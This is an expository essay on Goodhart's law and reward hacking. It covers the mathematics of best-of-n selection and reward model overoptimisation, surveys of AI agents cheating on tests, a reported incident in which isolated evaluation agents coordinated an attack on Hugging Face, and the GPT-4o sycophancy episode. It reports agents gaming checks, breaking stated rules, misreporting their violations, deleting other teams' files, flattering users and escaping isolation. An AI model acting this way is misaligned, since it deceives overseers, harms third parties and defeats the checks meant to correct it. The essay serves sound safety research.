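If errors in the score are independent of an answer's quality, picking the highest-scoring answer is, on average, at least as good as taking the first one. A good answer needs a smaller error in its favour than a bad one to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to be picked. Choosing from more answers can stop helping, or even undo earlier gains, but the average result can be worse than taking the first answer only if the errors depend on quality.

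In practice, a reward model's errors depend on the answer being scored. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then overrate long, rambling ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A single score has to summarise truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can get the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce.

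*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can write only five answers, and two scorers rate them.

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True value | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
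| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

An unselected answer has an average true value of 0.31. Scorer A overrates two rare answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 answers raises the average to 0.67, because the pool usually contains answer c and often lacks d and e. With 100 answers the average falls to 0.29, slightly worse than no selection, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.10. Scorer B overrates the most common answer, so selection lowers the average from the start. The average is 0.18 with 2 answers and almost zero with 10. No error is larger than 0.9, so neither failure depends on heavy tails.

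Reducing a scorer's errors can make its top-scoring answers worse. Kwa and colleagues consider a scorer that makes no errors on exceptionally good or bad answers, but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on answers within one standard deviation of average. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with lucky errors, because exceptional answers can't score above their true value. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the answers that pass it levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the better ordinary answers still have a slight advantage.) If the errors had the same distribution for every answer, the expected true value would rise without limit.

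El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. In their example, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but their tail gets heavier as the true value gets lower. Selecting for extreme scores therefore favours the options with the largest errors, which here are the worst ones, and the expected true value falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

They also simulate a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its user says they want. The proxy underestimates this effect but still has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Among 100,000 versions of the system, the one the proxy ranked highest had a true score of 986, while the best had 56,539.

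Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases without assuming independence. In the first, value and error are jointly normal. Write *a* for the variance of the true value, *b* for the variance of the error and *c* for their covariance. For a high threshold *m*, the expected true value of the selected options is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

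The fraction is one half when the variances are equal and the covariance is zero. As long as the true value varies more than the error, the fraction is positive whatever the covariance, so the true value keeps rising as *m* grows. Jointly normal errors can't make the true value rise and then fall, because the fraction doesn't change with *m*.

In the second case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the true value is smallest. Selection then drives the true value down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. A developer therefore can't use the heaviness of the tail as a simple measure of danger.

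### "Catastrophic" often means "average"

Researchers have given these outcomes confusing names. Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four, according to what happens as selection tightens:

| Name | What happens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative, and the true value reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The score becomes uninformative, but the true value still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The true value stays below its maximum |
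| Strong | The true value falls to its minimum |

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean that the true value ends up no higher than the original model's. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, this is only *weak* Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with a limited true value and power-law errors is also weak under these definitions, although they had called it strong because the score and the true value become negatively correlated.

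None of these names refers to human extinction. A return to the average is the second of the three thresholds described earlier, the point at which optimisation has gained nothing. For a chatbot, that means choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers and getting one of ordinary quality. Even "strong" means only that the true value reaches its minimum, which for an answer about cooking is a ruined dinner. But the average can also be dangerous if the options are plans that a very capable system could carry out and most of them would do great harm.

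Without independence, the true value may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover as selection tightens, according to theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues that Wahi summarises. There is only a weak general limit on the damage. If a scorer's errors all lie within a range of width *M*, the average error can't change by more than *M*√(KL/2). But it can't change by more than *M* anyway, so the limit is no use once the KL divergence passes 2 nats, at about the best of 19. Developers have to measure what happens instead.

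### Measuring where the true score peaks

Later work builds on a measurement by Gao and colleagues. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the "gold" model. It compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers to score well on a small model and scored the results with the gold model. Within the experiment, the gold model's score counted as the true score, so they could measure it directly.

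The true score rose and then fell. With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the results well:

best-of-*n*: true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: true score = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The constant *α* describes the early gain in the true score, and *β* describes how quickly that gain is lost. For best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if the true score peaked at 2 nats (the best of about 19 answers), the whole gain would be gone at 8 nats (the best of about 8,000). For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

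Larger reward models held up better under optimisation, with *β* falling smoothly as their size increased. In reinforcement learning *α* hardly changed, so the peak came later and was higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, whatever their size.

Making the model that writes the answers larger had much less effect. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers before optimisation and gained less from it. Its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy score and its true score was about the same. This comparison therefore doesn't show reward hacking getting worse as models get smarter, a trend that Wang, Tian and colleagues present their hypothesis partly as explaining. But it covers only two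 sizes, and neither model was capable enough to work out how to fool its scorer. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early, by limiting how far the model drifted. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the true score, so the results looked better than they were. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

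Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't cause the fall, and Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested. They conclude that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiment probably depended on quality, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, which is the extremal mechanism.

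The gold model is itself a proxy, as one of the paper's examples shows. A language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a small reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which is correct. The highest-scoring out of 100 was about a tornado, and the highest-scoring out of 30,000 was about a pothole. The gold model gave the pothole answer a higher score than the correct one.

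### More data, slowly

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer and larger models to measure how much optimisation pressure a given amount of data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Another model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and the researchers found the *n* that gave the highest true score for each proxy.

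The height of this peak followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *M*. For the smallest proxy, this relationship accounted for 99% of the variation in height, a plain logarithm for nearly as much, and a straight line in *M* for 57%. The pattern held when added noise changed a third of the comparisons.

√(ln *M*) grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.5 to 3.6. Doubling that 3.6 would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons, or roughly a trillion for every person alive.

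Aouad and colleagues derive the pattern from a simple model in which the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The improvement over an ordinary answer can then be at most

*σ*√(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The scarcer of the two, optimisation or data, sets the limit. If the KL divergence is much smaller than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, developers are wasting data. If it is much larger, the extra selection can't bring any further gain and may do harm. Since the KL divergence of best-of-*n* is roughly ln *n* − 1, the number of answers worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the number of human judgements behind the scorer.

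This is the closest thing so far to a quantitative law for a real optimisation method, and it is useful for choosing *n*. However, it describes the height of the peak but not the fall beyond it, and the argument for catastrophe depends on that fall.

### Selection, training and prompts

Developers can also optimise a system by rewriting its prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each question. Wahi compares this with selection and with training that changes the model's weights. His example with five answers shows why the danger of each method can't be judged by how far it can move a model, a ranking that would make training the most dangerous and prompts the safest.

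He represents training as a process that can shift probability freely among the five answers, and prompting as one that can shift it in only one direction, by a limited amount. With scorer A, which overrates rare answers, strong selection ends at a true value of 0.10, training at 0.40 and prompting at 0.60. Prompting can't get all the way to answer e. With scorer B, which overrates the most common answer, the limit doesn't help, and prompting ends at 0.04. The damage depends on whether the method can reach the scorer's mistakes, and some mistakes are very close to where it starts.

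These figures come from arithmetic, not from experiments with language models, but Wahi also reports a case from a working system. An automatic process revised the system's prompt so that an AI judge would accept more of its explanations. One revision raised the acceptance rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge favoured, but it did not change the system's precision in finding defects, which was its job. People can read a prompt and reverse a bad edit, which is much harder with a model's weights, but even a short edit can have effects that nobody would guess from reading it.

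Most remedies use the scorer less aggressively or make it harder to exploit. One is to choose at random among the *n* answers, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends this to several scorers, combining their scores with weights set using a small sample of questions with known correct answers. A scorer that is reliably wrong can receive a negative weight. In tests on questions about images and on mathematics problems, this made the system more robust to reward hacking without making it worse at the task.

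Adding more scorers improves accuracy only up to a limit when their errors are correlated. Suppose that each scorer picks the right one of two answers 84% of the time. Two scorers with independent errors reach 92% together, and four reach 98%. If every pair of scorers has a correlation of 0.5, no number of them can exceed 92%, the accuracy of two independent scorers. Reward models trained on similar data probably share many of their mistakes, and choosing the highest-scoring answer would favour answers that benefit from those shared mistakes.

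Developers can also collect new human judgements as the model changes. Gao and colleagues' curve predicts that doing this *k* times during reinforcement learning will raise the final true score by *βd* ln *k*. This assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round, which nobody had checked. New judgements reduce the harm from unfamiliar answers, but not the ordinary noise in the score.

### How much harm selection can do

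Best-of-*n* limits how much more likely a dangerous answer can become, whatever errors the scorer makes. If the model writes some kind of answer with probability *p*, the chance that one appears among *n* answers is at most *np*. Selecting the best of 1,000 can therefore make a dangerous answer at most 1,000 times as likely as before. An answer that the model would write once in a trillion attempts would be selected at most once in a billion. Quantilizers, a proposal for limiting how hard an AI optimises, rely on a similar bound.

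This makes plain best-of-*n* an unlikely route to catastrophe. The experiments show that ten bits of selection is enough to spoil an answer, but the original model could still have written that answer without selection, and somebody has to act on it. Training offers no comparable guarantee because, as Wahi points out, behaviour that was extremely unlikely in the original model can become readily available when the weights change.

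The guarantee is also useful only if *p* is small. A weak model almost never writes a plan that is both harmful and persuasive enough to fool its scorer, but a much more capable model might do so fairly often, and then a modest *n* would be enough to find one.

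## AI agents that cheat on their tests

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and try something else when its first attempt fails. It does much of the searching itself, whereas in best-of-*n* sampling a program outside the model does it. Developers usually give an agent a task and an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. An agent that keeps trying may find a way to pass the check without doing the task.

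In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that recent models were doing this. In one experiment it added various instructions to the same task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
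| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 runs for each instruction. If so, 80% and 95% differ by only three runs, so asking for intended methods may have made no difference. But no instruction came close to stopping the cheating.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

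Bostrom's hypothetical AI understands what its programmers meant but pursues something else. METR's results look like a milder version of this, but a model that cheats after being told not to may not recognise its method as cheating.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, checked whether agents recognised what they were doing. They gave seven agents small machine-learning projects with an optional shortcut hidden in the data. In one project, every row of data comes from a particular source, such as a user or a device, and the agent has to predict

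target = part that depends on the features + the source's own offset + noise

A legitimate model learns the first part. But the same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can also learn the offset by averaging a source's known values. This gives an excellent score on the public test but no advantage on a hidden test with new sources.

AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. A rule against such shortcuts, included in the instructions for half of the runs, lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. In at least 88% of the runs where both judges found hacking, six of the seven agents each showed that they knew about the shortcut by naming it or questioning the method. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

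The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found less self-knowledge when it gave models hacking exercises, in which they must find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system within set rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes broke the rules, for example by attacking a system that was not the target. When AISI asked about the violations, the models did not reliably admit them, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but in other cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it.

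"The genie knows, but doesn't care" is therefore about half right for these agents. They often know what people intend, but they seem to give those intentions some weight, though often less than they give to passing. The rule in Prasad and colleagues' experiment cut the cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 37.8%, which would be hard to explain if the model ignored its instructions. Agents also left the bait alone in 43% of all runs, whereas a maximiser of public test scores would have taken it every time unless it expected to be caught.

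### How often agents cheat

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 models cheat on tasks they could solve honestly. The agents process data, search logs, speed up programs or reconstruct lost records, sometimes in chains of up to seven tasks. They can take shortcuts because the workspace contains things like the script that checks their work, as it does in many public evaluations. Software logs every command and flags misuse by fixed rules.

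ImpossibleBench, a 2025 set of coding tasks by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, contains tasks with no honest solution. As Thaman explains, a program can pass the tests only by exploiting them, so every pass involves cheating.

The newest figures are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

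The table adds AISI's rates for individual models from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

| Test | Models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| AISI | 5 | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Prasad and colleagues | 7 | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
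| Gray Swan | 20 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

Kimi K2.5's low rate is misleading because the model logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. When it logged experiments, it hacked 46.8% of the time. AISI's rates are lower bounds, since its automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a test in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the task or appear to finish it.

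These rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.4 cheated in half of its runs in Prasad and colleagues' test and in about one in seven in AISI's. Difficulty is part of the reason. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available. The typical honest solution took 23 commands or other tool calls, up from 12. Every model cheated more often on these versions, including the two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard ones, whose rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Cheating also rose sharply when chains reached a fifth task, the first whose result the agent could not check for itself.

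The amount of cheating also depended on opportunity. When Thaman restricted the agents' access to files and made the checks stricter, the average rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed. Most of this cheating was therefore easy to prevent, at least for someone who knew in advance which shortcuts to block.

### Do more capable agents cheat more?

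Researchers have reached conflicting answers on whether more capable models cheat more, and Rogero lists several. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, the comparison of visible and hidden test scores mentioned earlier, found that more capable models generally cheat less. On METR's main set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model tested, and METR did not regard the results as a robust measure of its abilities. Yet Sol's cheating rate in AISI's exercises was 12.6%, slightly below that of the older GPT-5.4, and AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability across developers.

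In December 2026, the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to cheat far less than rival companies' models. Those two companies' models have the seven lowest cheating rates. Among four models that Gray Swan lists from a single week in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Age can't explain the 23-fold difference between the lowest and highest of these rates. The figures fit much better with AISI's explanation that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains its models.

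Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's models are improving. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* casts doubt on this result because the two models came out less than two months apart and OpenAI probably trained them in similar ways. That is a reason to check OpenAI's claim, but it isn't a measurement of how the models behave, and Gray Swan's low figure for a later Astra somewhat supports the claim.

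The argument about catastrophe may depend less on how often agents cheat than on what they do when they cheat. If a new model cheats half as often but each cheat does ten times as much damage on average, the expected damage is five times as high. Rogero argues that cheating has become more sophisticated, and the cases support this. GenProg passed a sorting test with an empty list, which required no understanding of what a test was. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking and looked for the answers online. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times.

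### Did it break a rule or misread one?

Some of what researchers count as cheating is debatable. In one of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. It noticed a folder containing a ready-made index and copied the answers in two steps. Thaman counts this as an exploit because the index belonged to the grader and the instructions never mentioned it, but a person might have thought it sensible to use the index. In 72% of the exploits where the model's reasoning was visible, the model gave an explicit reason, often efficiency or lack of time.

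Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested how much this behaviour depends on the wording of the instructions. He repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra plays chess against a very strong program and is told that the aim is to evaluate "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs, won 19 games and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer. Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count those tools as part of its ability. When he added a definition of "your own ability" as what Astra could work out by its own reasoning, it didn't use the engine in any of five runs, and lost all five. Just replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" reduced engine use to one run in ten.

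This differs from METR's table, where no wording helped much. Astra obeyed a clear rule even when that meant losing. Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish between a model that fails to infer an unstated rule and one that knowingly breaks a stated rule. Brendan Long replied in the comments by citing Yudkowsky's essay on wishes. Hoang could try many wordings and see which one worked, but someone who relies on an agent for real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they intended.

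The result is perverse instantiation whatever Astra believed, because a chess evaluator who discovered the engine would reject it. Whether Astra knew that still matters for predicting what would prevent this behaviour. Clearer instructions help if the agent misunderstood the task, but an agent that understands and cheats anyway needs different training or tighter controls.

Prasad and colleagues told agents to maximise the public score, and half of the runs included no warning about validity. An agent that used the shortcut in those runs was arguably following instructions, so the 54.0% rate in runs with an explicit rule is better evidence of disobedience than the overall rate of 57.1%.

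Another way to test whether a model has misread its task is to change what it believes about its grader. If it has misread the task, it should behave the same whether or not anyone is likely to notice a shortcut. *Why do models task game* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's behaviour depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success would earn points. So misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model.

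### What training rewards

A model that adjusts to its grader probably learned to do so in training. The clearest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. After that, V3 was trained mainly to imitate good examples, while R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning. In Thaman's tests, V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four kinds of task. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But at each of the four companies Thaman covered, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning also cheated more.

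A shift of this size takes little optimisation. With V3 as the reference model, the KL divergence needed to raise the cheating rate from 0.6% to 13.9% is at least

0.139 × ln(0.139/0.006) + 0.861 × ln(0.861/0.994) ≈ 0.31 nats

per run. That is between the figures for choosing the best of two answers (0.19) and the best of three (0.43). Reinforcement learning changed R1-Zero far more than this overall, but only a small part of the change had to favour cheating.

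The Qwen team at Alibaba plotted a coding agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, against the number of training steps, with and without a block on reward hacking. Rogero presents the curves as some evidence that training strengthens whatever cheating earns reward. The comparison with the blocked version is useful because a score can rise either when the agent gets better at repairing software or when it looks up the repair more often. The agents also tried to get around the block with other commands.

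Faulty tasks make cheating worse. According to *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified and found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features the task description never mentioned. A model trained on such tasks may learn to work out what the grader checks for, because following the description isn't enough to pass.

As Rogero describes it, Højmark and colleagues, in a 2026 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, fine-tuned o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers want and about what the grading algorithm rewards, then tested it where these conflicted. o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and increasingly so as training progressed. A model with only fixed habits, such as editing test files, would have no reason to respond to new beliefs about its grader. The result therefore suggests that training had partly led o3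 itself to search for ways to achieve something close to the training objective. This is evidence from only one model, and Maier and colleagues are right that nobody should assume this happens.

### From one task to others

Cheating on a coding test does little harm in itself, but it might teach a model to misbehave more broadly. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues in which a model learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to Rogero's summary, the model then became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training with human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who judged the model by chatting to it would have thought the problem was fixed.

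In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on examples of reward hacking that did only minor harm, and its rate of hacking on other tasks rose from 28% to 78%. This shows how easily hacking carries over to other tasks once a model has learned it, but not how readily models learn it without being given examples.

The most successful remedy in the Anthropic study was to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still hack, but it is then following instructions, and it picks up much less of the other misbehaviour. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why this works and that later research has found gaps. Penalising models for what they write in their reasoning is riskier, because they can learn to hide their intentions and carry on hacking.

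These experiments strengthen the argument for catastrophe in one respect. In most of the earlier cases, a flawed objective caused problems on its own task, but here a flaw in one narrow test changed how a model behaved elsewhere, including towards the people overseeing it. Ordinary training mistakes could therefore lead to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, though the models in these experiments were far too weak to threaten anybody's survival.

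Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those next to a cheat copied it, compared with 2% of the others.

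### How much harm cheating agents have done

In everyday use, the harm is usually small. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of the incidents as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a slightly wrong answer. Only 6% of incidents involved reward hacking, and a larger share involved agents that did more than their users had asked.

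Agents have gone further when faced with tasks they could not complete. AISI once set a hacking exercise that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A security alert went off and no harm resulted, but AISI thinks the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

The most serious case came in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended, though the people who set the tasks did not know this. The agents that joined the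 attack seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

No one had given these agents a hostile goal, and none of them needed superhuman intelligence. Two of Kovarik and colleagues' premises held on a small scale. An imperfect goal gave the agents a reason to interfere with things outside their task, and the restrictions on them failed. Having so many agents made it more likely that at least one would get past the restrictions. If 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past some restriction, an engineer who tested one agent would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but the chance that at least one agent succeeds is about 86%. If the agents are isolated, only about two of them are likely to get past it, but if they can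 share what they find, all of them might.

The attack was far from a catastrophe, and more skill at hacking would not have been enough to make it one. The agents were trying to pass an evaluation, and their activity died down once many of their runs had ended. In its Frontier Risk Report, completed before the attack, METR had found no agents taking egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It also expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

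Perverse instantiation by AI systems below superhuman capability has ranged from worthless test scores to an attack on another company's computers. The worst cases came from agents that had many options and no honest way to succeed. A model's rate of cheating on ordinary tests would not have predicted these cases. People could still intervene, whereas Bostrom's example assumes they lose that ability.

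Intervening did not always solve the problem. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before a crash revealed the activity in early July. OpenAI withdrew the access the models had gained, fixed the weaknesses it had found and carried on training. Within days the agents were communicating again, and the attack on Hugging Face began shortly afterwards.

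## Products tuned to clicks and approval: harm from mild optimisation at large scale

The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents searching hard for a way through. Some researchers think catastrophe could also come from much weaker optimisation, if companies and governments apply it widely and long enough. In that case, no single system would have to be powerful or break any rule. The best evidence about how this might begin comes from consumer products, which companies have tuned to clicks and approval for years.

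### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

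Giving approval more weight in training can be enough to make flattery score higher than honesty, even if the model is no more capable and the training no longer. Suppose that an honest reply to someone's poor business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. The honest reply wins by 0.71 to 0.66 if approval makes up 30% of the total, but loses by 0.65 to 0.70 if approval makes up half.

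OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing the results, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

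The A/B test was a weak check for sycophancy because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had been trained on, and a model that flatters users will tend to get good ratings. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval or on someone having anticipated sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, though many of them may never have used the faulty version. At that scale, one seriously harmful reply for every 100,000 users would mean 5,000 a week, and a test on 5,000 people would have only about a 5% chance of revealing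 even one.

OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because users could see the flattery, the company still had the old model, and it could switch back without coordinating with anyone else. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but it still measures approval, and Kovarik and colleagues warned that such a measure can itself become a target.

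### Goblins

A much sillier fault lasted longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. OpenAI investigated in November 2025 and wasn't especially alarmed, but the mentions became hard to ignore a few months later with GPT-5.4.

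OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned a goblin or gremlin. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers then became training examples. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction telling it to stop.

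Nobody was harmed, and Rogero mentions the episode only as an early step towards more deliberate reward hacking. But the repair was harder than with GPT-4o, where OpenAI could go back to a clean earlier version. This time OpenAI could at least search its data for the word "goblin". A slight tendency to agree with people would have been much harder to find, because no particular word gives it away.

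### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have optimised for users' reactions on a similar scale for much longer. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether this ranking gave users what they wanted.

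The researchers recruited 806 US users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The newest tweets served as a baseline, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

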